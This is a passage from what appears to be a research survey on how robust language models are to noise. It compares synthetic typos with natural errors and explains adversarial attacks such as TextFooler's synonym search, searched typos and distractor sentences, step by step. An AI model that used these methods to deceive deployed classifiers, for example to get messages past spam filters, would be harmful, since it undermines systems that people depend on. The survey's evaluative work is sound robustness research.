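| CharacterBERT, typo training | 0.634 | 0.498 | 0.713 | 0.443 |
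| BERT, self-teaching | 0.616 | 0.443 | 0.725 | 0.433 |
| BERT, typo training | 0.620 | 0.434 | 0.737 | 0.408 |
| CharacterBERT | 0.609 | 0.355 | 0.716 | 0.297 |
| BERT | 0.608 | 0.298 | 0.722 | 0.283 |
| BM25 | 0.497 | 0.256 | 0.527 | 0.212 |

The seven systems rank in the same order on simulated and real typos. When they are ranked by how much their scores drop, the order matches for 20 of the 21 pairs (τ = 0.90). The order is quite different on corrected queries, so this agreement can't simply reflect which systems are best on clean text. Training on simulated typos also helped with real ones, raising the BERT retriever's score from 0.283 to 0.408. Self-teaching raised it to 0.433.

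The average drop was larger for real typos (0.33) than for synthetic ones (0.20), the reverse of the result for typing noise in NoiseQA. The two sets contain different queries, so this doesn't show that real typos are more harmful in general, but it does mean testers can't assume that synthetic noise always exaggerates the damage.

In *Typo-Robust Representation Learning for Dense Retrieval*, Tasawong, Ponwitayarat and colleagues (2023) tested ten retrievers (five training methods, each with BERT and CharacterBERT) on the same 60 real queries and on 6,980 other queries with simulated typos. The retrievers ranked similarly in the two tests, both by score (τ = 0.87) and by drop from the clean score (τ = 0.91). Here each test has its own clean score, so a lucky clean result can't affect both drops. Even among the eight retrievers trained on typos, τ is 0.86 for both scores and drops.

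These are the best results for predictive validity in any of the studies, but the conditions favoured agreement. Zhuang and Zuccon chose real queries that each had one of the kinds of typo their program makes, 15 for each of four categories, which excluded other kinds of error. The retrievers also differ mainly in how their designers dealt with typos, whereas general language models differ in many other ways. With only 60 queries, many of the differences between neighbouring systems are not statistically significant.

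Rankings on simulated and real typos might agree less for a more varied group of retrievers. Two further retrievers, ANCE and TCT-ColBERTv2, had no typo training. They scored 0.448 and 0.449 on simulated typos, slightly above the BERT retrievers with typo training, but only 0.340 and 0.310 on real typos, well below them. Including them lowers τ by score from 1 to 0.72. However, 20% to 30% of their top results on the real queries had no relevance judgments, which may have lowered their scores unfairly.

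Real typos were also unusually easy to repair. After Microsoft's spelling checker corrected the real queries, the BERT retriever regained 99% of what it had lost. It regained 88% on simulated typos, though this was measured on a larger set with a different score. In Belinkov and Bisk's experiment, Google's spelling checker recovered only 18% of the points that Google Translate had lost to natural errors in French, and 32% in German. Those errors included wrong homophones and wrong verb forms, which a spelling checker can easily miss. Results for one kind of natural noise therefore don't necessarily apply to another.

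### What is known about newer language models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have correlated performance drops on synthetic noise with drops on natural noise across a range of language models. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro tested 42 models on natural edits but left the relationship between the two kinds of robustness to future research. In image recognition, where researchers have made such comparisons, robustness to synthetic changes has correlated only inconsistently with robustness to natural ones.

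Many current tests, such as Liu and colleagues' combination of simulated learner English with typos, include no natural noise. Others include both kinds but were not designed to compare them. *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists*, a 2025 paper on groups of cooperating language models, uses random punctuation as synthetic noise and recorded misspellings as human-like noise. Any difference in results between the two would reflect the difference between punctuation and spelling as much as the difference between synthetic and natural noise.

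*Unsure but Certain* (2026) compared synthetic and natural noise directly, but in only one model. It tested LLaDA, a language model that fills in a text's words in several passes instead of writing from left to right, on 400 school maths problems. The model solved 37% of them when they contained synthetic letter swaps and 76.5% when they contained real human typos. The human typos came from a source without numbers, so they left the problems' quantities intact. The paper gives this as the reason those problems remained largely solvable. The gap of almost 40 points is therefore weak evidence of how realistic the swaps were.

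The same paper used both kinds of noise to test a new way of estimating whether the model's answer is right. It scored how well the estimates separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect separation). The new method raised the score from 0.575 to 0.665 with letter swaps and from 0.633 to 0.781 with human typos. Results with letter swaps therefore correctly predicted that the method would help with natural noise, although they were far off in predicting accuracy.

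*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) suggests that the type of perturbation may hardly matter. No type was consistently harder for models than the others, and the paper describes them as largely equivalent sources of noise. This fits the finding by Náplava and colleagues that the amount of noise matters most. But some of the perturbations, such as replacing spaces with tabs, leave every word intact, so the result may not hold for misspellings.

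Models' scores on synthetic and natural noise can correlate highly even if robustness to one doesn't predict robustness to the other. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) compared language models' rankings on original benchmarks and on versions with altered wording. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the changes lowered scores significantly but left the ranking almost the same (τ = 0.98). If natural noise also barely changes the ranking, models will rank almost the same on synthetic and natural noise. A tester could then predict the ranking on natural noise just as well from the clean benchmark.

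The same kind of change to a text can affect models differently on different tasks. On MMLU, larger models' performance dropped more when the wording was altered (a correlation of 0.84 between size and drop), while on the reading-comprehension benchmark SQuAD it tended to drop less (−0.47). A study that compared synthetic noise on one task with natural noise on another could therefore find no relationship even if the synthetic noise were perfectly realistic.

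### The missing experiment

A proper test would need text from real users with the errors left in. People could write requests in their own words, and editors could correct the errors without changing anything else. A program would then add synthetic noise to the corrected versions, matching the originals in the amount of noise and the treatment of numbers. Each request would exist in three versions with the same correct answer. Language learners' writing would need its own set, since the effect of synthetic typos can't be expected to predict the effect of a missing article.

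At least 20 or 30 language models of different sizes and from different developers would answer the clean, synthetic-noise and natural-noise versions. The main result would be the correlation, across models, between the drop in score on synthetic noise and the drop on natural noise. The analysis should also check whether the clean score and the synthetic drop together predict the natural drop better than the clean score alone.

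The number of questions matters more than it might seem. Real errors often cost only a few points, so the differences between models are small and chance can hide them. With random error in both measurements, the correlation a tester observes is roughly

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂), where R = s² / (s² + e²).

Here s is the standard deviation of the true drops across models, and e is the standard deviation of the random error in one measured drop. R₁ is the value for synthetic noise, and R₂ is the value for natural noise.

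Suppose the true drops vary by 3 points on synthetic noise and 1 point on natural noise, and correlate perfectly. If the models' answers are as unstable as they were in Hu and colleagues' tests, the random error with 200 questions is about 1.9 points. R₁ is then 9 / 12.6 = 0.71 and R₂ is 1 / 4.6 = 0.22, so the tester would observe a correlation of only about 0.39. With 8,300 questions, the error falls to 0.3 points and the observed correlation rises to 0.95.

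This calculation assumes that the random errors in the two drops are independent, which they are not if the tester subtracts both noisy scores from the same clean score, as in the comparison with NoiseQA's figures. The tester could solve this by splitting the questions into two halves and measuring the synthetic drop on one and the natural drop on the other, each against that half's own clean score.

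## How do expert-designed attacks differ from cheap edits?

Cheap edits, such as random letter swaps, don't depend on the model being tested, whereas experts design attacks to make that model fail. They either write a program that tries many changes on the model or exploit a weakness they already suspect.

Papers often use the same term for expert-designed attacks and simple edits. *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) describes word substitutions from a ready-made software library as "adversarial attacks", although the library generates them without using the tested models' answers. A model that handles such edits well may still fail when an attacker searches for substitutions that change its answers.

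### Average and worst cases

Suppose a test allows a set A(x) of altered versions of a text x. Let fail(x′) be 1 if the model gives a wrong answer to version x′ and 0 if it gives a right one. A tester can then define three failure rates, each an average over all the texts x:

- random rate = average of Σ q(x′ | x) · fail(x′), where q is the probability that the program produces x′
- natural rate = average of Σ p(x′ | x) · fail(x′), where p is the probability that a person who means x writes x′
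- attack rate = average of max fail(x′) over all x′ in A(x)

For each text, the maximum is 1 if any allowed version makes the model fail. A weighted average can't exceed the largest value in it, so the random rate can't exceed the attack rate if the program draws all its versions from A(x).

Neither rate determines the natural rate. If people write only versions in A(x), the natural rate can be anywhere from zero to the attack rate, depending on how often they write the harmful ones. If they also write versions outside A(x), such as sentences with missing words, the natural rate can be higher than the attack rate.

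Suppose a film review has 20 replaceable words with ten candidate replacements each, and exactly one of these 200 replacements makes the model fail, whatever happens to the other words. A program that replaces five random words has a 5/20 chance of picking the crucial word and a 1/10 chance of giving it the harmful replacement, so it would make the model fail on 2.5% of such reviews. A search that tries all 200 replacements one by one would make the model fail on 100% of them.

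The natural rate depends on the harmful replacement. If the replacement is *there* for *their*, and 5% of writers make that mistake in this review, the natural rate is 5%, twice the random rate. If it is a synonym that nobody would write by accident, the natural rate is zero.

Random edits become an attack if the tester repeats them and keeps the worst result. In this example, 91 random versions would have a 90% chance of including the harmful replacement. Trying every set of five replacements would mean testing about 1.55 billion versions, so attacks use shortcuts that can miss failures. The true attack success rate is therefore at least as high as the measured rate.

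In *Reliability Testing for Natural Language Processing Systems*, Tan, Joty and colleagues (2021) combine average-case and worst-case tests in one procedure. For each text, a program samples versions that vary in one chosen respect, such as spelling or grammar. The average-case result is the model's mean score on these versions, and the worst-case result is its lowest score. They recommend stating how far the worst case may fall below the average.

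One practical advantage of the worst-case test is that testers can calculate the attack rate without knowing how likely each altered version is. A tester who doesn't know how often learners write *advices* can still check whether it makes the model fail.

Some attacks look for the smallest change that makes a model fail, as Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022) describe in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*. The result is a distance instead of a rate, and a larger distance means the model is more robust.

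### How TextFooler searches for harmful synonyms

TextFooler is a well-known word-substitution attack that Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* It needs the model's answers and confidence scores but no access to the model's internals. The program works as follows:

1. It deletes each word in turn and measures how much the model's confidence in its answer falls.
2. It ranks the words by this fall and drops function words such as *the* and *when*.
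3. For the highest-ranked word, it takes up to 50 neighbours with a cosine above 0.7 from counter-fitted embeddings.
4. It keeps only neighbours with the same part of speech as the original.
5. It puts each of these into the sentence and uses a second program to reject those that change the sentence's meaning too much.
6. It gives the remaining versions to the model. If any of them changes the answer, it chooses the one closest in meaning to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the replacement that lowers the model's confidence most and moves on to the next word.

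For example, if a model is 95% confident that a review is negative but only 60% confident without the word *contrived*, that word scores 0.35. If deleting a word changes the answer, the score also includes the rise in confidence in the new answer.

TextFooler reversed an older neural network's classification of one review by replacing *contrived situations* with *engineered circumstances* and *totally* with *fully*. Without ranking words and querying the model, it would be a careful form of nearest-neighbour substitution.

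Jin and colleagues also ran the attack on BERT by replacing randomly chosen words instead of the most important ones, keeping the share of replaced words the same. The table shows BERT's accuracy.

| Task | Clean text | Random words | Most important words | Words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a short film review positive? | 86.0% | 68.3% | 11.5% | 16.7% |
| What is a news item about? | 94.2% | 80.8% | 12.5% | 22.0% |
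| Does one sentence follow from another? | 89.4% | 59.2% | 4.0% | 18.5% |

Choosing the words by importance roughly quadrupled the average loss. The "random words" column overstates the effect of random substitution, because the program still searched for the most harmful synonym for each word.

These rates depend heavily on which replacements the tester allows. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) tightened TextFooler's limits on meaning and grammar, and the attack's success rate against BERT on short film reviews fell from 91.1% to 10.6%. A slower genetic search, which combines and alters promising versions over many rounds, reached 95.0% with the original limits and 12.0% with the stricter ones. TextFooler's shortcut therefore missed some failures, but changing the limits affected the success rate far more than changing the search method.

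Many of the failures were also specific to one model. When TextFooler altered long film reviews to fool an older network, BERT still classified 90.2% of them correctly, close to its accuracy on the originals. Altered sentence pairs transferred better between models, and those that fooled InferSent, another older system, lowered BERT's accuracy from 89.4% to 67.7%.

### Random and searched edits in language models

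A search can use ordinary typos too. The program in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) makes only neighbouring-key errors, doubled letters, missing letters and extra spaces. It uses the model's internal calculations to find influential words, tries a batch of typos in them and keeps the one that most raises the probability of a fixed reply saying that the model can't answer. It repeats these steps to add each further typo.

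For comparison, another program placed the same kinds of typo at random. The table shows accuracy with four typos per question on GSM8K, a set of maths problems, and BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Model and benchmark | Clean | Random typos | Searched typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 43.7% | 39.2% | 27.1% |
| Mistral-7B, BBH | 50.0% | 48.4% | 39.1% |
| Gemma-7B, GSM8K | 39.9% | 40.3% | 29.8% |
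| Gemma-7B, BBH | 42.4% | 41.2% | 33.5% |
| Vicuna-33B, GSM8K | 38.2% | 37.4% | 26.4% |
| Vicuna-33B, BBH | 52.1% | 52.2% | 42.5% |

Typos chosen by search lowered scores by 11.3 points on average, compared with 1.3 for random typos. A hurried typist could make any one of the searched typos, but is unlikely to make all four in the places where they do the most harm. Yin and colleagues found a similar gap in their searches for learners' errors.

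Gan and colleagues tested Vicuna-33B on typos they had found by searching on Mistral-7B, yet the typos hurt it about as much as the other two models. The typos were probably in words that any reader needs to solve the problem, which agrees with Zhu and colleagues' finding that typos do more harm in relevant sentences.

In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the choice of replacement separately from the choice of position. They picked random positions in encyclopedia text and replaced the token at each one with either a random token or the most harmful of 50 candidates. They then scored how badly language models predicted the text, with higher scores being worse. With up to 5% of tokens replaced, the score of the small model GPT-2 rose from 3.92 to 4.81 with random tokens and to 5.38 with the most harmful candidates. The most harmful candidates did more damage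 than random tokens in all six models, at both 5% and 30%.

The same paper shows why comparisons need equal amounts of noise. Keyboard typos in 5% of characters raised GPT-2's score to 5.91, more than the searched replacement of 5% of tokens did. At that rate, typos damage about 23% of five-letter words, so they altered far more of the text. The scores are not strictly comparable, since typos also change how the model splits the text into tokens.

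Chan and colleagues tested four versions of GPT-2 (released in 2019) and two small Qwen2.5 models, and did not measure task accuracy. No study appears to have compared searched and random edits on the strongest models of 2025 or 2026. This comparison is hard for anyone outside the companies that own those models, because many searches need confidence scores or access to a model's internals.

Cheap edits are much easier to run on many models than expert-designed attacks. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested how well 41 models identify what a user wants, such as setting an alarm. Among the 28 models that scored reasonably well on clean text, random typos lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by only 1.3 points and the others' scores by 6.9 to 26 points. The paper warns that this small loss does not guarantee robustness, because it tested only one random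 set of typos on 500 requests. Other random typos might do more harm, and typos found by searching for ones that cause errors probably would.

### Distractor sentences

Experts can also attack a model without altering any of the original words. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added a misleading sentence to the end of each paragraph in SQuAD. They suspected that models looked for a sentence resembling the question without checking whether it answered the question. Their procedure had four steps:

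1. A program changes the question's meaning. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with their nearest neighbours in GloVe.
2. It picks a false answer of the same type as the right one, such as a place for a place.
3. It turns the changed question and the false answer into a statement.
4. Paid workers correct the grammar and reject any sentence that contradicts the right answer.

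The question *What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?* led to the sentence *The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution.* Nearest-neighbour substitution can change a sentence's meaning, and this weakness is an advantage here. ABC and NBC have similar embeddings but are different companies, so the new sentence looks relevant without answering the question.

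Jia and Liang used the same approved sentences in two versions of their test. In one, they added a randomly chosen sentence. In the other, they tried up to five sentences on the model and kept the one that led to the worst answer. The table shows F1 scores.

| Who answered | Original paragraph | Random sentence | Worst of up to five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 models, on average | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
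| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

Adding a random distractor sentence lowered the models' scores by 28.8 points, and searching for the worst one lowered them by only another 10.2. Most of the harm therefore came from the experts' idea, which was good enough that a randomly chosen sentence usually worked, whereas nearly all the harm from typos came from the search.

People's scores fell by 13 points in the worst case, but Jia and Liang attribute much of the drop to ordinary mistakes. Up to five groups of people answered each question, so at least one group was likely to get it wrong even without a distractor. Searches for attacks on language models have the same problem. Hu and colleagues found that some answers change when a tester reruns the same questions, so a search that keeps the worst of many answers will count some random errors as successful attacks.

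The 16 models ranked similarly on the random and worst-case versions (τ = 0.83), but their ranking on the original paragraphs matched the worst-case ranking much less closely (τ = 0.33). A tester who only wanted to know which model resisted distractors best could therefore have used the random versions without searching for the worst case.

Jia and Liang also ran a search that could add any ten words, however meaningless. It lowered the average score of four models from 75.7 to 6.7. Most sequences found with one model left the other three scoring between 45 and 61, whereas grammatical distractors found with one model lowered the others to between 32 and 40. The ten-word sequences mostly exploited quirks of a single model, while the grammatical distractors exposed a weakness that the models shared.

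Typos test whether a model is too sensitive to changes that don't matter, while distractors such as the NBC sentence test whether it misses changes that do. Robustness to one may not help with the other. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) trained a model to resist small, harmful changes to its word embeddings. This improved its ordinary scores but made it little more robust to distractors.

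Training on the distractors raised one model's score on them from 34.8 to 70.4, but the retrained model scored only 39.2 when Jia and Liang moved the extra sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different false answers. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual false answers.

### Stress tests for inference

In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) studied the mistakes of a leading system that had to decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They sorted the errors by likely cause and wrote programs that produce thousands of test examples for several of these causes. One of the programs makes simple edits to one word of the second sentence, either swapping two letters or replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key. The table shows the average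 accuracy of six models. Guessing would give about 33%.

| Test | Example or change | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | – | 70.5% |
| Spelling | *the* → *teh* | 61.6% |
| Fewer shared words | *and true is true* added to the second sentence | 53.3% |
| Length | the same phrase added five times to the first sentence | 52.8% |
| Negation | *and false is not true* added to the second sentence | 47.2% |
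| Numbers | *350 pounds* / *less than 750 pounds* | 28.7% |
| Opposites | *I love the Cinderella story* / *I hate the Cinderella story* | 16.2% |

The last two tests use newly constructed pairs, so their scores are not directly comparable with the clean score. Still, 16.2% is well below chance. The models usually labeled the second sentence as following from the first, probably because the two sentences shared nearly all their words.

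The models ranked in almost the same order on the spelling test as on the test with fewer shared words (τ = 0.87), but their order on the spelling test did not usefully predict their order on opposites (τ = −0.20). The simplest model just adds up word embeddings. Its score fell least with spelling errors, but it scored lowest on opposites. These correlations are rough because there were only six models, but they show that a model can do well on typos and still seriously fail to understand the text.

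Naik and colleagues based their tests on one system's errors, which may have put that system at a disadvantage. It scored highest on the original pairs but lowest on negation and on the test with fewer shared words. The added phrases, such as *and true is true*, are also unlike natural noise, because people rarely end sentences that way.

Training on the negation phrase raised one model's score on that test from 51.4% to 68.9%. But the retrained model scored only 49.0% when the added phrase was *green is not red*.

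### Contrast sets

A contrast set is a group of small edits to a test example that usually change the right answer. In Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, researchers wrote such edits by hand for ten benchmarks they knew well. For example, one edit replaced *once* with *before* in *Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut*, which reverses the order of events.

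The experts who wrote the contrast sets did not check how a model answered while making their changes, because they did not want to target one model's quirks. Contrast sets are therefore expert-designed tests but not attacks in the strict sense. The table gives accuracy for the first two benchmarks and F1 for the others. The last column shows how often a model answered the original and all its altered versions correctly.

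| Benchmark | Original | Altered | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8% |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0% |
| Finding who or what a text refers to (Quoref) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9% |
| Arithmetic about a paragraph (DROP) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0% |

People scored almost the same on original and altered film reviews (94.3 and 93.9), so the altered reviews were about as hard for people as the originals. On Quoref, however, people's scores fell from 95.2 to 88.4, so greater difficulty may explain part of the models' loss there.

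Gardner and colleagues point out that such a test can reveal a weakness but can't prove that a model has none, because nobody can write every possible change. Attacks that don't try every allowed version have the same limit.

Nearest-neighbour substitution can accidentally produce contrast examples, as when it changes *Tuesday* to *Wednesday*, but these are fair tests only if the tester also changes the correct answer. Wang and colleagues see tests that keep the answer as complementary to tests that change it.

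### People against algorithms

Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) compared human attackers with four attack programs in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*. They asked 43 paid online workers to fool a RoBERTa model that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 93.8% accuracy. The workers could only replace single words and had to preserve the meaning and grammar. They saw the model's response after each attempt, and colours marked the words that influenced it most.

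The programs attacked the same 170 reviews. BAE takes its candidate words from a masked language model, and SememePSO from a database of basic units of meaning. The third column shows how many successful attacks kept the review's original sentiment, as judged by other people. The last two columns are averages over the successful attacks that kept it.

| Attacker | Success | Sentiment kept | Words replaced | Queries |
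|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 7.5% | 10.9 |
| Genetic search | 38.2% | 86% | 6.9% | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 4.0% | 293 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 8.4% | 515 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 5.4% | 140,956 |

Multiplying the first two percentages gives a rough rate of valid successes, about 28% of reviews for people and about 92% for TextFooler. Readers found no significant difference in naturalness between people's successful attacks and those of the programs.

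In one review, TextFooler changed *one of the dullest movies* to *one of the neatest movies*. Readers still judged the review very negative, but the model classified it as positive. So an attack can reverse the meaning of a word without changing the review's correct label.

People needed far fewer queries, but the comparison overstates their advantage. Their count leaves out the queries that produced the coloured highlights, at least one for each word in the review, while TextFooler's count includes the queries it used to rank the words. Mozes and colleagues also note that nobody could ask a person to make thousands of attempts.

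In a further experiment, language technology researchers succeeded less often than the paid workers. Specialists may therefore be more useful for designing a search or finding a general weakness, as Jia and Liang did, than for altering reviews one by one.

### Cost and coverage

The cost of a test depends on whether it uses computing time, people's time or both. The figures below are examples from the studies above, not typical prices.

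| Method | Cost for each text | What it mainly finds |
|---|---|---|
| Random edit | One query | Failures that are common among the allowed edits |
| TextFooler on BERT | About 60 to 4,400 queries, depending mostly on length | Rare failures close to the original text, many specific to one model |
| Distractor sentence | Up to five edited versions, each checked by three people | A weakness that many models share |
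| Stress test | One query, after specialists have studied a model's errors | Failures of one known type |
| Contrast set | Usually 1 to 3 minutes of an expert's time per change | Failure to notice a change in meaning |
| Attack by paid workers | About 28 minutes per review | Failures that a person can find by trial and error |

Developers can reuse a handwritten test, so the work per model falls as they test more models, but they have to run a new search for harmful changes on each one. Reusing the results of an old search saves computing time, but it can make a new model look robust only because the harmful changes were specific to the old model.

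### What a worst-case result is good for

Rare failures matter when a system has many users. Suppose natural noise causes a serious error in one message out of 10,000. A test with 1,000 random messages has about a 90% chance of missing the error, while a service that handles ten million messages a day would make it about 1,000 times daily. A search for failures could find the error before release if it includes the kind of change that causes it.

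An average can also hide a group of users who have a much worse experience than everyone else. Tan and colleagues argue for worst-case tests partly for this reason, and compare them to software engineers checking a program with extreme values. They also doubt that people can predict which inputs will make a complex model fail, so handwritten tests are likely to make it look more reliable than it is.

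Some users are hostile. A spammer can rewrite a message until it gets past a filter, so the filter's average performance on random typos is a poor predictor of how well it will stop spammers. An attack is a more realistic test of robustness against such users.

An attack rate is a poor measure of everyday reliability. TextFooler fooled RoBERTa on 99.4% of film reviews, but a person writing a review doesn't try hundreds of versions and submit the one that most misleads the model. The rate also rises as the tester allows more changes, and it doesn't measure how many of those changes cause a failure. Two models can have the same attack rate even if one fails on a single version of each text and the other fails on half the versions.

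Tan and colleagues suggest restricting the search to one realistic kind of variation at a time, because attacks that change several things at once often produce unnatural text. This restriction makes the failures easier to interpret, but to estimate how common they are, a tester still needs to know how often people write the text that causes them.

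## Do readers accept the altered text as natural and unchanged in meaning?

Counting a model's changed answer as a failure assumes that the right answer has stayed the same. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris and colleagues give an example in which the TextFooler attack changed "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" in a favourable film review to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's answer changed from positive to negative, which counted as a successful attack, but many readers would also call the altered review negative.

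An altered text is valid if readers still give it the original's label, and natural if they believe a person wrote it. Replacing *Tuesday* with *Wednesday* can change the label even though the text still looks natural, and strange wording can make a text look unnatural without changing its label.

### What 378 readers thought of nine attacks

Attack designers have often relied on very few judges, such as two for TextFooler and three for BERT-Attack. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, used 378 adult judges. They ran nine word-substitution attacks on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, using film reviews from two collections and customer reviews from Yelp. They kept only the altered texts that changed the model's answer, and no text was longer than 50 words.

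Each reader saw five altered texts mixed with five unrelated, unaltered ones. They labelled each as positive or negative and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. They then looked for the changed words in four more altered texts and compared these texts with the originals.

Readers gave the original label to 71.9% of the altered texts and 88.8% of the untouched ones. They judged 60.3% of the altered texts to be computer-altered, but also 21.4% of the untouched ones, perhaps because the instructions told them to expect altered texts.

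| Attack | How it works | Given the original label | Judged computer-altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| IGA | Evolutionary search | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| Kuleshov | Word-by-word search | 86.8% | 63.9% |
| TextFooler | Word-by-word search | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| FGA | Evolutionary search | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| PWWS | Word-by-word search | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | Masked language model | 71.1% | 63.9% |
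| PSO | Evolutionary search | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| CLARE | Masked language model | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| BAE | Masked language model | 55.4% | 50.6% |

Readers gave the original label at rates that did not differ significantly between untouched texts and texts altered by the first four attacks. On texts altered by BAE and CLARE, readers did little better than guessing, although they found these texts less suspicious than most. One would expect this because both attacks use a masked language model, which chooses words that fit the sentence whether or not they keep its meaning.

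Dyrmishi and colleagues write that readers would put 28.1% of the altered texts in a different class, but readers also mislabelled 11.2% of the untouched texts. If they make such mistakes equally often on altered texts, about 22% of those texts had switched sentiment. Alternatively, about 44% may have lost any clear sentiment, so that readers had to guess.

The 50-word limit may also make these attacks look worse. A longer review contains more clues to the writer's opinion, so one bad substitution is less likely to reverse the opinion readers infer. Dyrmishi and colleagues acknowledge that readers might perceive changes in longer texts differently.

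The suspicion figures are not a fair comparison between attacks. Readers were more suspicious when a larger share of the words had changed. FGA and IGA never changed more than 20% of the words, while the texts selected for the other attacks had up to 40% changed, with many near that limit. TextFooler normally changes fewer words than that, so its usual output may look more natural than the texts these readers saw.

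The readers' command of English made almost no difference to the labels they chose, but it did affect their suspicion.

| Level of English | Readers | Gave the original label | Judged computer-altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited working proficiency | 59 | 72.4% | 54.8% |
| Professional proficiency | 183 | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| Native or bilingual | 136 | 70.7% | 57.0% |

Native speakers reported added grammar errors in 45.0% of comparisons, the highest rate of any group, compared with 31.7% for readers with limited English. However, native speakers were less suspicious than readers with professional proficiency.

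Dyrmishi and colleagues report that readers judged 44.6% of texts with grammar errors to be computer-altered, but 73.0% of texts without them. This looks like a mistake in the analysis. Their questionnaire asked whether each text respected the rules of grammar, so they may have counted "yes" as an error. If so, readers were more suspicious of ungrammatical texts, as one would expect. The mistake would also explain why CLARE appears to have the most errors when readers saw its texts alone and the fewest when they also saw the originals.

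### How many substitutes are synonyms

In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) had readers judge single word substitutions made by four attacks on news items and Yelp reviews. Readers saw the changed word with a few words of context and rated whether the change preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), where 5 means "somewhat agree".

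| Attack | Average rating | Substitutions rated above 5 |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% |

Most attacks change several words. If each substitution has a probability q of being acceptable, and p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change i words, the share with only acceptable substitutions is

p(1)·q + p(2)·q² + p(3)·q³ + …

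A text with one TextFooler substitution has a 24% chance of passing, a text with two has about a 6% chance, and a text with four has a 0.3% chance. Using the actual numbers of changes, Hauser and colleagues estimated that 96% to 99% of the successful attacks did not preserve meaning.

This figure is compatible with the larger study, in which 85.9% of TextFooler's texts kept their label, because a review can lose many details and still be clearly negative. The label matters for deciding whether a sentiment model has made a mistake, but the details matter too if the model has to translate the review or answer questions about it. Wu and colleagues had people compare whole paragraphs before and after substitutions from plain GloVe embeddings, and participants judged the meaning intact in 65% of cases.

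The wording of the question also affects the result. In a first trial by Hauser and colleagues, surprisingly many workers accepted pairs such as *good* and *bad*, apparently because both words fit the same sentences. The researchers then had to explain in the instructions the difference between fitting a sentence and preserving its meaning. Long texts cause a similar problem, because a reader may call two reviews similar without noticing the changed words. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that people labelled its altered film reviews almost as accurately as the originals, but suggests that the reviews' length may have made it harder to tell whether two versions were identical.

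Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, checked substitutes against the dictionary WordNet instead of asking people. PWWS takes all its candidates from WordNet, regardless of which sense of a word the writer meant. In *I highly recommend it*, for example, the synonym *commend* would fit, but *urge* belongs to another sense of *recommend*. Of 26,600 substitutions PWWS made in news items, 20.2% were synonyms in the right sense, 75.4% were synonyms in a different sense, and most of the rest were other forms of the same word.

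They also looked at the 30 nearest neighbours of each replaced word in counter-fitted GloVe embeddings, the kind TextFooler uses. On average, only 0.22 of the 30 were synonyms in the right sense and 1.01 in another sense. BERT's top 30 suggestions for a hidden word contained fewer of each, 0.08 and 0.36 on average. These counts are too low, because WordNet omits some acceptable substitutes and nobody checked the remaining words by hand. Still, 27 of the 30 GloVe neighbours were neither synonyms, antonyms nor forms of the original word, so an attack depends heavily on its filters to reject bad candidates.

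### Why similarity scores miss bad substitutions

Counter-fitting mostly keeps opposites from having similar word embeddings, but it leaves other problems. Chiang and Lee tested how well requiring a minimum similarity between counter-fitted embeddings separates correct synonyms from each kind of bad substitute. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is about as good as guessing.

| Bad substitute | Separation from correct synonyms |
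|---|---|
| Opposite | 0.980 |
| Random rare word | 0.919 |
| Random common word | 0.900 |
| Synonym in the wrong sense | 0.627 |
| Another form of the same word | 0.433 |

A word has one embedding for all its senses, so *urge* is as close to *recommend* in a film review as in travel advice. Other forms of a word tend to be closer to it than its synonyms are. A higher minimum similarity therefore favours substitutions such as *recommends* for *recommend*, which usually break the grammar.

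Many attacks add a second filter that compares whole sentences. A sentence encoder turns each version into a list of numbers, and the attack rejects the new version if the two lists are not similar enough. These lists change little when most of the words stay the same. When Chiang and Lee replaced words with their opposites, the similarity fell about as much as it did with synonyms. After they replaced ten words with random common ones, it was still roughly 0.8, and the minimum that attacks require is often 0.85 or lower.

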